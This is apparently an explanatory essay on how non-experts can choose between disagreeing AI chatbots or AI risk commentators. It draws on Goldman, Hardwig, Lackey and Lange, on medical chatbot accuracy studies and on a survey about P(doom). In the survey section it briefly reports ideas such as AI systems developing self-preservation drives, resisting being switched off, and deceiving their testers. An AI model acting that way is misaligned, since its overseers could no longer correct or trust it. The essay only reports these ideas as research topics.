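# How non-experts can choose which AI system or AI expert to defer to

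## Choosing between experts whose answers you cannot check

People get most of their beliefs about medicine, physics and the economy from others who know more than they do. *Deference* is believing something because a source says so, rather than because of one's own assessment of the evidence. It causes little trouble when sources agree, but when they disagree, a person who cannot judge the answers has to decide whom to believe. It is unclear whether she can do this for good reasons or only by guessing.

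In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the problem in the form that later philosophers took up. A *novice*, someone who knows she cannot judge the answers in a domain from her own knowledge, must choose between two *putative experts*. These are people or systems presented as experts, whether or not they are. Goldman asked whether she can justifiably trust one more than the other while remaining a novice. Millions of people now face this problem when they ask an AI system for advice or try to decide how worried to be about AI.

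### Two cases

A woman with a pain in her side suspects a kidney stone and asks two chatbots whether she needs a scan. The first answers no, and the second recommends a CT scan. She has no medical training. The scan would cost money and expose her to radiation, but without it, something serious might be missed.

Chatbots do disagree in this way. *Evaluating large language models for renal colic imaging recommendations* reports a test in which three chatbots got the same questions about scans for renal colic, the pain that a kidney stone causes. On one question, Gemini's answer was no imaging, while Copilot and ChatGPT both recommended CT. The study's consensus panel also chose no imaging, and Gemini matched the panel more often overall (on 19 questions, against 12 for each of the others). But a chatbot that is more accurate overall can still be wrong on a particular question. *Accuracy of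 ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity* reports a similar test on pain from a compressed nerve root in the lower back. Gemini matched the clinical guidelines on 63% of questions and Copilot on 44%, yet on one question Gemini's answer was "do not" while Copilot, Perplexity and the guidelines all had "should do".

Which chatbot a person asks makes a difference. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians assessed four chatbots' answers to the same 222 patient questions and found 21.6% of Claude's answers problematic, 27.5% of Gemini's, 31.5% of GPT-4o's and 43.2% of Llama's. Only Llama's gaps from Claude and Gemini were statistically significant, so the study did not settle how the other three rank against each other. All four are older models, and the percentages are a poor guide to the products on sale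 today. Many people face this choice, since ChatGPT alone was receiving more than 40 million healthcare questions a day in early 2026, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

Suppose a voter is choosing between two candidates, one of whom wants strict limits on AI development. He listens to two hypothetical AI researchers, who both hold chairs at well-known universities and have published in the field for decades. One thinks there is a one in five chance that AI causes a catastrophe within thirty years, while the other puts the chance at one in a thousand and considers the subject a distraction. Both are *AI risk commentators*, people who publicly judge how dangerous AI is or how fast it will advance. The voter cannot follow the technical work that either of them cites.

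The woman can also ask a doctor, and she may find out within days whether the advice was good. The voter has no similar profession to consult about catastrophes, and he has to vote long before anyone knows the outcome.

### Blind trust

The worry that novices cannot choose between experts at all is very old. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks how anyone could tell a real doctor from a pretender. He reasons that testing a doctor means finding out whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether his treatment is right, which nobody can do without knowing medicine. So only a doctor can expose a false doctor, just as craftsmen can usually recognize others of their own craft. Socrates was attacking a particular definition of temperance, but his argument, if sound, applies to every patient.

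The modern version comes from the philosopher John Hardwig. His *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) begins with a list of things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He thought these beliefs were rational because a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. She may know, for instance, that the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry, even if she could not repeat it or understand its results. Hardwig doubted that he could ever possess the evidence for relativity himself, because he had struggled with freshman calculus. He argued that people who insisted on judging everything for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than people who deferred, so on many questions it is rational to let the expert decide.

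In a 1991 paper, Hardwig called this trust "blind", at first with the qualifier "at least partially" and later without it. Goldman objected that if a layperson's trust is blind, she seems to have no rational justification for it, even if she ends up with knowledge. He argued that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may have her own reasons for thinking that this expert's grounds are better than the rival's. Their views are closer than the word "blind" suggests, since Hardwig's 1985 paper already based the layperson's belief on her reasons for trusting the expert. But they disagree about how much such reasons can show. Hardwig thought that a layperson asking good questions could spot only the more obvious quacks, and that to make finer distinctions she would have to ask other experts and so depend on them too.

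Hardwig granted that when experts disagree, the layperson has no method for deciding and must either suspend belief or reach a conclusion by an admittedly nonrational route. In a footnote he allowed that she could defer to the best experts if someone could rank them, but added that even the best will sometimes disagree. Another footnote mentions a patient with conflicting medical opinions, but advises only that he not diagnose himself, even after reading up on the problem. By this advice, the woman with the pain in her side should not research kidney stones and then overrule both chatbots, but it doesn't help her choose which one to believe.

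Later critics of Hardwig argued that laypeople have more to go on than he allowed. Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, summarize the reply: a person usually has indirect evidence, such as several sources confirming the same report, signs of an informant's sincerity and competence, or an expert's rate of successful predictions. Miller himself has defended Hardwig against this reply. He argues that scientists often announce discoveries on defective evidence and that hearers cannot tell these announcements from well-supported ones, so whatever turns a hearer's belief into knowledge must lie partly outside her own head. That may well be right about knowledge, but it matters less for choosing between experts, because someone who cannot tell a sound finding from a defective one in a particular case may still have evidence that one source produces defective findings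 more often.

### How the novice's position differs from an expert's

Experts also have to decide which colleagues to believe, but they can check them against their own knowledge. The philosopher Philip Kitcher described how scientists do this. A chemist, for example, compares what a colleague says with her own beliefs about chemistry, and trusts him more the better the two fit. She can also rely on what third parties think of him, if she has already tested those third parties against her own beliefs. Goldman points out that both methods start from her own opinions about the subject. A urologist could assess the two chatbots this way in a few minutes, but a novice has no opinions in the domain, or none she trusts enough to use as a test.

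Goldman also assumed that time, cost or lack of ability prevents the novice from becoming an expert before she has to decide, so she cannot solve the problem by studying urology herself.

Goldman compared a non-expert to a juror hearing two eyewitnesses who contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime and has no view of his own about who committed it, but he can still judge the witnesses by finding out whether each was at the scene and how well each one sees. Goldman asked whether non-experts can do something similar when the witnesses are experts who claim to see something that takes years of training to see.

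Some philosophers hold that people have a general right to believe what others tell them, other things being equal, without any such inquiry. Faulkner, in *Testimony and Trust*, traces this view to Thomas Reid in 1764 and Tyler Burge in 1993. Burge's principle entitles a person to accept what someone presents to him as true, so long as he understands it and has no stronger reason against it. This is plausible for asking a stranger for directions, but Goldman showed how easily other evidence can override the entitlement. Suppose you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and color of each passing vehicle. You may believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold.

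The general right gives no guidance when two sources conflict. It entitles the voter to believe the researcher who says one in five and equally to believe the one who says one in a thousand, but he cannot believe both. To choose between them, he has to rely on what he learns about the two researchers or on the opinions of others. Goldman left the dispute about the general right unsettled because the novice's problem is the same whichever side wins.

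### Esoteric and exoteric claims

A novice can check only some of an expert's statements. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if it belongs to the expert's field and the novice cannot tell from her own knowledge whether it is true, and *exoteric* if she can find out whether it is true. She cannot assess some esoteric statements because she does not know the vocabulary, but there are others she understands and still cannot assess. The voter has this second problem, since he knows what "a one in five chance of catastrophe" means but cannot tell whether the estimate is right.

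The same statement can be esoteric or exoteric, depending on the position of the person judging it. Goldman's example is a prediction that Santa Fe, New Mexico, will have a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130. It is esoteric for an ordinary person in 2000, who could only guess whether it is true, but exoteric for anyone standing in a Santa Fe street on that day, who can look up and see. Similarly, a car owner cannot tell beforehand which repair will fix the engine, but she can hear that it runs once the mechanic has finished.

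Track records offer a way around Socrates' argument that only an expert can recognize another expert. If a person repeatedly makes claims that novices cannot check at the time but later see were true, the novices can infer that this person has some knowledge they lack. For example, people who know no astronomy can see that eclipses happen when astronomers predict them.

Claims differ greatly in how soon non-experts can check them. Whether the woman had a kidney stone may be clear within a week. A forecast that AI systems will perform a particular task by next year can be checked next year. The claim that AI will cause a catastrophe within thirty years can be confirmed only if the catastrophe happens, and it can't be refuted until the thirty years are up.

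### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use, without claiming that the list was complete.

- **Arguments.** She can look at how each expert defends her own view and criticizes her rival's.
- **Agreement.** She can find out how many other putative experts take each side.
- **Outside appraisal.** She can consult *meta-experts*, sources whose judgment concerns who is an expert, such as a university that grants degrees or an organization that evaluates AI models.
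- **Interests and biases.** She can ask what each expert stands to gain from being believed, and what else might distort her opinion.
- **Track record.** She can look up how often each expert's past answers turned out right, on questions whose answers are now known.

The philosopher Neil Levy disputes that novices can use this list, arguing that only experts can apply such criteria properly.

### How much one answer should change a belief

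Weighing any of this evidence requires one calculation. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 50% chance that she needs a scan, and a chatbot recommends one. The chatbot gets such questions right 80% of the time, whether or not a scan is needed. Of 100 people in her position, 50 would need a scan. The chatbot would recommend one to 40 of those 50, and mistakenly to 10 of the other 50. Since 40 of the 50 people who receive the recommendation need a scan, her belief should rise to 80%.

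The general rule uses the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Here the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so her odds rise from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If she had started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the same recommendation would have raised them only to 4 to 9, about 31%. She would then be right to think that she probably did not need the scan, even though the chatbot was just as reliable.

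A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is worthless, and a source can have a ratio of 1 while being right most of the time. A chatbot that recommends a scan to everyone is right 80% of the time if 80% of the people who ask need one. But it would have recommended the scan whether or not this woman needed it, so its answer gives her no evidence about her own case. This is why the example had to specify a chatbot that is right 80% of the time *whichever answer is true*.

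The same arithmetic works when two chatbots disagree, provided they do not tend to make the same mistakes. If a second, equally reliable chatbot answers that she doesn't need the scan, its ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or one quarter. Four times one quarter is 1, which puts her back at 50%. If the second chatbot is right only 60% of the time, its ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two thirds, and the two answers together give about a 73% chance that she needs the scan. So conflicting answers help her only if she has reason to think one source is more reliable than the other.

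### What it means to choose rationally

A novice chooses rationally between two sources when she gives one more credence than the other for reasons available to her. She doesn't have to prove that source right. Goldman asked both whether a novice can justifiably accept one expert's view outright and whether she can justifiably lean toward one. At 73%, the woman will be wrong in more than a quarter of such cases, even though she made no mistake in reasoning.

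Even if you prefer one source to another, both may be wrong. One might recommend a CT scan and the other no scan, when the right answer is an ultrasound. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports an audit in which researchers put health questions to five chatbots in February 2025 and found about half the answers poor. The researchers designed the questions to draw the models toward misinformation, so the figure overstates the error rate in ordinary use. Still, someone comparing two of those chatbots on such a question would often have been choosing between two poor answers.

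A novice who trusts one source more than another does not have to adopt that source's answer outright. Suppose the voter thinks it 70% likely that the researcher who says one in a thousand has the risk about right, and 30% likely that the one who says one in five does. His own estimate should then be 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 6%, which is roughly sixty times higher than the estimate of the researcher he trusts more.

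## What counts as an expert, and whether AI systems and AI risk commentators qualify

The voter reached his estimate of 6% by assuming that one of his two researchers had the risk about right, but perhaps neither did. A professor can publish for decades and still be no better than the voter at estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. If that is true of both researchers, he gains nothing by weighting their estimates carefully. Whether it is true depends on what makes someone an expert.

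### More true beliefs than most people

In 2001, Goldman defined an expert in a field as someone who has more true beliefs about it than most people, or fewer false ones, or both, and who can work out answers to new questions. He also set an absolute minimum, so the best-informed member of an ignorant crowd is not automatically an expert.

Goldman's condition that experts have fewer false beliefs allows the wrong people to qualify. In *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, Croce imagines a herbalist who suspends judgment about everything to do with conventional drug trials. She has no false beliefs about a new cancer drug because she has no beliefs about it, while the oncologists testing it probably have several. A patient should still ask the oncologists, who make more mistakes than the herbalist only because they try to answer more questions. Croce agrees with two earlier critics of Goldman,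 Oliver Scholz and David Coady, that having fewer false beliefs should not make anyone an expert.

A definition of expertise that counts only true beliefs could include a gullible person who believes everything he hears, since he may hold more true beliefs than his cautious neighbors, along with a great many false ones. In *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, Grundmann instead requires an expert to form many beliefs about the field reliably, to do so better than most people, and to meet a sufficiently high absolute standard.

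He then describes someone who meets this standard but is clearly not an expert. Max knows no advanced mathematics, but his friend Andrew is a world-famous mathematician who answers anything Max asks. Max can therefore correctly answer almost any mathematical question, though he could not do the simplest research-level proof. Croce gives a similar example, in which a ski instructor named Denny memorizes the answers to 10,000 physiology questions so that his brother can cheat in an exam.

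### Understanding

Scholz and Croce think that Denny lacks understanding. For Croce, understanding a field means grasping how its parts connect, and its degree depends on how wide a picture a person can fit a fact into, how many connections they see, and how well they can tell which facts matter. Denny knows only which answer goes with which question. Croce also thinks that an expert must be able to advance the field, which takes qualities such as curiosity and perseverance as well as understanding.

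Grundmann objects that requiring experts to understand why their answers are correct asks too much. His example is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who found correct solutions to very hard problems without having proofs. Grundmann infers that Ramanujan did not understand why his solutions were correct. Yet he was so reliable that other people should have taken his word, and it would be odd to deny that he was an expert.

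The example is weaker than it looks, because someone who cannot prove a formula may still see how it connects with many others, and those connections are what matter to Croce. Grundmann gives better counterexamples to the requirement that experts advance their field. A scientist who can no longer speak or write after a stroke may still think clearly about her subject, and an expert on wine need not contribute to any science.

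### Evidence and the skill to use it

By Grundmann's own definition, an expert has more evidence about the field than most people at the time, reasons from it better than they do, and is therefore good enough at reaching correct answers. Max fails because he cannot reason from mathematical evidence at all. Grundmann uses Ptolemy to show that expertise depends on the date, since he was an expert astronomer in antiquity but would know less than a high school student today. Grundmann also discusses Franz Gall, who claimed to read people's characters from the shape of their skulls. Gall was never an expert because nobody can read character that way, even though he presumably knew more about his theory than anyone else alive.

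Coady rejects the absolute standard. He thinks that people who are much better informed than the rest of their community are its experts, however little they know in absolute terms. Croce illustrates this with Emma, a young woman who has read an introductory medical textbook and belongs to a closed community run by a faith healer. Croce argues that if the purpose of experts is to help laypeople, Emma is her community's medical expert.

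Emma's neighbors should certainly believe her over the faith healer. But how strongly they should believe her depends on how often she is right, and beating a faith healer is a poor measure of that. So the absolute standard matters to a novice whether or not she calls Emma an expert.

### Reputation, and knowing the literature

A person's reputation may not match their expertise. Grundmann mentions unrecognized geniuses and charlatans. Reputations also go out of date. Peter Duesberg was a famous virologist before he began to deny that a virus causes AIDS. A later section covers what a novice can learn from degrees and awards.

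Goldman also distinguished two senses of "expert", and the difference matters a great deal for AI risk. Every field has main questions, such as whether a drug works, and secondary questions about the evidence, such as what the trials found and who has criticized them. An expert in the *strong* sense gets unusually many of both right, while an expert in the *weak* sense knows the evidence and the debate but may be wrong on the main questions.

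The voter's two researchers disagree so much that, if they mean the same thing by "catastrophe", at least one of them is badly wrong. At most one can therefore be a strong expert on that question. Both could still be weak experts, in which case either could give him an accurate account of the arguments, including the other's.

### Does a language model relay answers or work them out?

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from a huge amount of human writing. It would be natural to compare the model to Max and the writing to Andrew.

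DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, thinks models do more than this. He points out that a model knows lead melts at about 327.5 degrees Celsius, but if a user tells it to suppose that lead melts at 100 degrees, it can work out what would follow. Denny could not do that with his memorized answers. DuVall concludes that some models qualify as experts in some fields under both Goldman's and Grundmann's definitions. His main doubt is whether models can contribute to scientific progress, because he thinks they lack the agency to work on a field's open problems without a prompt.

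Mathematics is the clearest test, because nobody could have told the model how to solve an open problem. In a July 2026 comment on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), Eric Steinhart wrote that AI systems were good at combining old ideas but did not seem to produce many deep new insights. He allowed that this might be changing. An AI system had reportedly just proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, and mathematicians were still reviewing the proof.

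Stronger evidence came on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimization problems. The release included a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contained a completely new construction.

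Max could never have done this, because Andrew didn't know the answer either. A system that proves such a conjecture has the evidence and reasoning skill that Grundmann requires, at least in that part of mathematics. It also meets Croce's requirement that experts advance their field. DuVall denies that language models understand anything, but anyone who says this about a system that proves famous conjectures would need to explain what understanding would add.

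The woman with the pain in her side can infer very little from this. The chatbot on her phone may not be the model that proved the conjecture. And a mathematical system can check its own proofs, but no program can check whether she needs a scan. Competence in one field is weak evidence of competence in another. DuVall similarly argues that rightly judging a model to be an expert in organic chemistry does not justify trusting it on algebraic combinatorics, or trusting a different model on chemistry.

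On medical questions, the chatbot may well be relaying a guideline, as Max relays Andrew's answers. That need not worry her, because Max is almost always right, and asking him a mathematical question would be nearly as good as asking Andrew. But if the guideline does not cover her case, for instance because she is pregnant or has only one kidney, she needs a source that can reason from her circumstances.

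### Authority without beliefs

A different objection to trusting AI systems is that they cannot be what philosophers often call *epistemic authorities*, sources whose superior position gives you a strong reason to believe what they tell you. Bell (2026) explains in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that, on the usual view, an authority passes on its knowledge by testimony, which requires an intention to communicate. An authority also needs beliefs of its own for others to defer to. Present AI systems probably have neither beliefs nor intentions.

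The philosopher Rico Hauswald argues that the usual view is too narrow and that there can be *artificial epistemic authorities*. He starts from the fact that people already defer to some things that have no beliefs or do not testify. Bell reports that Hauswald defines a source as an authority on a claim if facts about the source indicate that the claim is true strongly enough that you should accept it.

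Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, gives several reasons to agree that some AI systems qualify. They already give advice as human authorities do, and in some narrow fields they are more accurate than people. The gap between system and user resembles the gap between expert and layperson, and users cannot follow the system's reasoning, just as patients often cannot follow a doctor's. Lange thinks it seems so plausible that some AI systems already serve as authorities that we have reason to drop the requirement that authorities have beliefs.

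On Lange's account, it is also easier to be an authority than an expert, because authority is relative to a particular person. Croce's example is a grandmother with a vague grasp of zoology who teaches her grandson how fish breathe. She is an authority for him but not an expert. Similarly, a chatbot could be an authority on kidney stones for the woman without having a urologist's expertise.

Bell objects that Hauswald's definition is too broad. A tree's rings reliably indicate its age, so the definition would make the tree an authority on how old it is. Bell seems right that "authority" is the wrong word here, but anyone who wants to know the tree's age still has excellent reason to count the rings. The more useful contrast is between the rings, which indicate only the tree's age, and a chatbot, which answers whatever the woman asks, including questions on which it is unreliable, often in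 the same confident tone. She needs to know which questions it answers reliably. Lange therefore advises users to withhold or revisit their deference when a question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system.

Other critics focus on responsibility. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that language models cannot be authorities if nobody can hold them accountable. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, hold that a machine's "assertions" justify belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. Hauswald replied to Mizrahi in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective in January 2026, and the title of his reply is a question about why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines".

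Hauswald's question is a good one. Accountability gives the woman some evidence that a doctor is reliable, since a doctor who could lose his license has a reason to be careful. But she can get evidence of reliability in other ways. People are right to believe a thermometer even though nobody holds it accountable. If the advice turns out to be bad, she will have good reason to want someone who answers for it, but that reason concerns redress rather than whether the advice is reliable.

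Some of the remaining disagreement is about the word "expert". *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply to another critic that the comparison with human experts was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert.

Bell points out that redefining "expert" does not tell a user which of two AI systems to believe. He suggests reasoning about a system as if it were a human witness, then checking whether the relevant differences undermine the comparison. A record of accuracy means much the same for a chatbot as for a doctor, but sincerity does not if the chatbot has no beliefs to be sincere about.

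### Which field studies AI risk?

No single field covers the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe within thirty years. Machine learning researchers and forecasters study how fast AI systems improve. Safety researchers study whether very capable systems would pursue aims their makers did not intend. Security specialists can assess whether such systems could get past human defenses, and economists know more than engineers about how companies would behave under competition. Philosophers have examined whether the arguments connecting these questions are sound.

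Suppose the voter splits the risk into three steps, with invented numbers. He thinks there is an 80% chance that AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe within thirty years, a 30% chance that such systems would then act against human interests, and a 30% chance that people would then fail to stop them. Multiplying these gives about 7%. Suppose a machine learning professor then convinces him that the first number is exactly right, but the voter realizes the last one could be anything from 5% to 60%. The total could be anything from about 1% to 14%, so the professor's expertise on the first step leaves most of the uncertainty in place.

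*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked at how far knowledge of one part of the subject goes with knowledge of another. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only 9%, or about ten people, were safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship program in which Field was doing the survey.

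Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers tended to fall into two clusters. People who held the view Field calls "AI as controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they misbehave, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. People who held the other view, "AI as uncontrollable agent", tended to agree that advanced systems will develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The clusters overlapped, since 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe, while 43% also thought that catastrophic risks were overstated.

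Field also asked how well respondents knew certain concepts, including *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The idea is central to many arguments for AI risk, but 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Safety researchers knew somewhat less about technical machine learning than the other groups.

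People who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research rather than rejecting it.

That may be part of the explanation, but the survey cannot establish it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because people who find a worry plausible read more about it. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are probably more likely than others to believe in it, but that doesn't show that skeptics disbelieve because they know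 too little.

Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly gave each participant one of four short readings. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants' opinions hardly changed, and the data were too weak to show any effect. A short passage is a poor substitute for years of reading, so the result is only slight evidence against his explanation.

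The survey is also dated. Only 27% of respondents thought that existing methods could produce AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, and they answered well before the mathematical results of 2026.

The figures on familiarity still matter to the voter, because a machine learning researcher who has never encountered the main arguments for AI risk lacks part of the relevant evidence. Such a researcher is not yet even a weak expert on the risk as a whole. A safety researcher who knows those arguments but knows little about how engineers build AI systems may be missing a different part of the evidence.

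### Is anyone good enough?

Some people clearly know more about AI risk than most voters do, but it is much less clear whether any of them meets an absolute standard of expertise on a question like human extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on growth and existential risk, lists estimates of the risk as 0% from Yann LeCun, about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, and almost 100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning, so knowing the technology well evidently does not lead people to the same answer.

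Some of the spread in these estimates comes from experts answering different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many experts give no timeframe, and that "doom" can mean extinction or a permanent loss of human power. One person could put extinction by 2050 at 2% and another could put a permanent loss of human power at any time at 20% without disagreeing. But different definitions and timeframes are unlikely to explain the gap between 0% and almost 100%, so some of these people are far off.

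There is also reason to doubt that anyone has become good at this kind of estimate. Weather forecasters improve because they find out every day whether it rained, but nobody has had such feedback on human extinction. Someone may still have the risk about right, and for good reasons, which would make her an expert in the strong sense, but the voter could not tell. *The Economics of p(doom)* sets out scenarios to match the published guesses but makes no prediction of its own.

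On Coady's view, the voter could still call the best-informed commentators experts, but that would not make their estimates much more reliable. Suppose a commentator does only slightly better than guessing on such questions, warning of disaster 55% of the time when the danger is real and 45% of the time when it is not. Her warning has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so a voter who thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was real should raise that to about 12%. On narrower questions, such as whether current AI systems deceive the people testing them, safety researchers can run experiments and find out when they were wrong, so the voter should give their answers much more weight.

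## How much weight a trusted source should get

Suppose the woman with the pain in her side has decided that one of the chatbots is more reliable than she is. It recommends a scan, but she suspects she has only pulled a muscle. She could drop her own opinion and believe the chatbot, or she could treat its answer as strong evidence and weigh it against her own reasons. Philosophers call the first policy *preemption*, because the chatbot's answer replaces her own reasons, and the second the *total evidence view*.

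### The argument for preemption

Joseph Raz developed the idea of preemption for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski adapted it to belief. As Lackey explains in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Zagzebski thinks you still have your own reasons when you defer, but they stop counting toward what you believe. Similarly, a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it does not weigh the law against being in a hurry.

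Raz's argument has five steps:

1. On some range of questions, the source is right more often than you are, and you know this.
2. You have no other relevant information.
3. If you make up your own mind first and then give the source's answer some extra weight, your own view will still win sometimes.
4. When the source's answer wins, you make mistakes at the source's rate. When your own view wins against it, you make mistakes at your own higher rate.
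5. So you reach the source's accuracy only if you follow it every time.

Suppose you and a source each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The source gets 80% right, you get 60% right, and your mistakes are independent of the source's. You would agree on 56 questions and both be right on 48 of them. On the other 44, the source would be right 32 times and you 12 times. Following the source every time gives 48 + 32 = 80 right answers. Siding with yourself in half of the disagreements, picked at random, gives 48 + 16 + 6 = 70.

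Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats always predict green and are right 75% of the time. People predict green about 75% of the time, which makes them right only about 62.5% of the time.

Lackey points out that you could do as well as the rats without preemption, by treating the source's word as evidence so strong that it always outweighs your own. In the example with 100 questions, the source's answer has a likelihood ratio of 4 and yours 1.5, so you would never overrule the source if you weighed them correctly. You would also know better how confident to be. When you and the source agree, the answer is right 48 times out of 56, or 86% of the time, but when you disagree, the source is right only 73% of the time. If you discarded your own opinion, you would be 80% sure in both cases, and might skip a second opinion when you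 and the source disagree, which is when you most need one.

### Objections to preemption

Raz's argument assumes that you have no other relevant information, but sometimes you do. Lackey suggests that you would do better to follow an authority except when you are certain it is wrong. Suppose you feel certain in six of the 44 disagreements and are right in five of them. Overruling the source those six times raises your total from 80 to 84. If you are right in only two of the six, your total falls to 78. So making exceptions helps only if you are right in more than half of them, and a novice has little reason to think that her feelings of certainty about medicine are that reliable.

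Some advice is so bad that even a novice should reject it. Zagzebski imagines a physician who prescribes you 4,000 pills an hour for life. She says you may then stop regarding him as an authority, because you are surer that you shouldn't take the pills than that he is a good guide to your health. Lackey seems right to object that reaching this conclusion means comparing his advice with what you already know, which is the weighing that preemption was supposed to replace.

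Lackey also worries about people who grow up in bad communities. Zagzebski allows deference when you conscientiously judge that an authority's beliefs would survive your own reflection better than beliefs you worked out yourself. Someone raised among white supremacists could sincerely judge that the group's teachings meet this condition, because she would be reflecting with beliefs the group gave her. The total evidence view would help her if she had some evidence from outside the group. But if all her evidence came from the group, weighing it would probably lead her to the same beliefs.

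Another objection, from Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy, is that people who defer in this way cut their beliefs off from their own reasons. Lange thinks this is worse with AI, because a doctor who adopts a system's diagnosis may not know what the system based it on. Lackey adds that if you later stop trusting an authority, you may have no other evidence for your belief, because you never looked for any. A novice loses less than a doctor by deferring, since the novice had few medical reasons to begin with.

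For choosing between experts, the most important objection to preemption is that it does not tell you what to do when two authorities disagree. If each one's word replaces all your other reasons, you cannot weigh one against the other. Even if you defer only to the more reliable one, as a defender of preemption could suggest, you still need evidence about both to identify it, and the other's disagreement should still make you less confident.

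### Lange's rule for AI systems

Lange defends a total evidence view for AI. Under his rule, a user should defer by default to a system that has proved more reliable than she is, but should withhold or revisit her deference in four situations. Outside those situations, her own reasons don't affect what she ends up believing, so in practice the rule resembles preemption with exceptions. A novice can follow it only if she can tell when an exception applies.

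One exception is a question outside the system's tested domain. The woman could find out that researchers have tested chatbots on scans for kidney stones. But if she is pregnant, she may not realize that her pregnancy could put her case outside what they tested.

Another is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors. She is unlikely to notice these in her own conversations, since she can't tell which medical answers are wrong. If she asks the same question several times and the answers conflict, at least one is wrong. But a chatbot that makes the same mistake every time would pass this test, so she mostly depends on other people's tests.

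Lange also tells users to hold back when a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees. A user can easily find disagreement by asking a second chatbot, but she doesn't know whether that chatbot is comparably reliable, which is the problem she started with.

The last exception is for users with evidence that the system's answer probably does not take into account. Novices often have such evidence. The woman knows that she lifted heavy boxes yesterday and had a scan last month, but the chatbot does not have this information unless she mentions it. Lange suggests giving the system such information and asking again, which is much safer than overruling its answer. The voter rarely has evidence about AI that researchers lack, so this exception will seldom help him.

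People who ought to withhold judgment may not do so. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with access to AI advice almost stopped suspending judgment. Advice that conflicted with a participant's tentative answer raised their confidence when it should have lowered it, even though the advice was usually wrong. When paid for accuracy, participants sought AI advice less, suspended judgment somewhat more and answered more accurately, but the payments only partly corrected the effect.

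Lange thinks few current systems qualify for deference by default, because that would require sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to notice the exceptions. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical validation come closest. If he is right, the woman should treat a general chatbot's answer as one piece of evidence rather than as her default belief.

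### Epistemic modesty

Some people think she should defer much more, though to experts as a group rather than to one source. Gregory Lewis, a former doctor, defends a strong form of *epistemic modesty*. He thinks you should match your beliefs to an idealized consensus of the relevant experts, and give your own impression no more weight than that of any other equally well-informed person. Lewis and Oliver Habryka debated this view at an effective altruism conference in 2018. Habryka agreed with much of it in theory but thought that people who applied it naively would go wrong.

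In Lewis's main argument, a person spends two hours searching the web and concludes that Iraq has no chemical weapons. If a stranger told you he had done this, you would barely change your mind, since many people have looked into the question for much longer. Lewis thinks you should give your own two hours of searching the same small weight, because the search is equally good evidence whoever did it.

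Habryka's reply begins with the problem of deciding who the experts are. In forecasting tournaments, *superforecasters* (people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments) have often outperformed specialists in the subject. Lewis accepted this and said a modest person should follow whoever has the better record of prediction, whatever their status. But he admitted that choosing the experts is hard. People can get the answer they want by choosing which group to count as experts. For example, theologians agree that God exists, philosophers tend to be atheists, and philosophers of religion tend to be theists, perhaps because religious people are drawn to that field.

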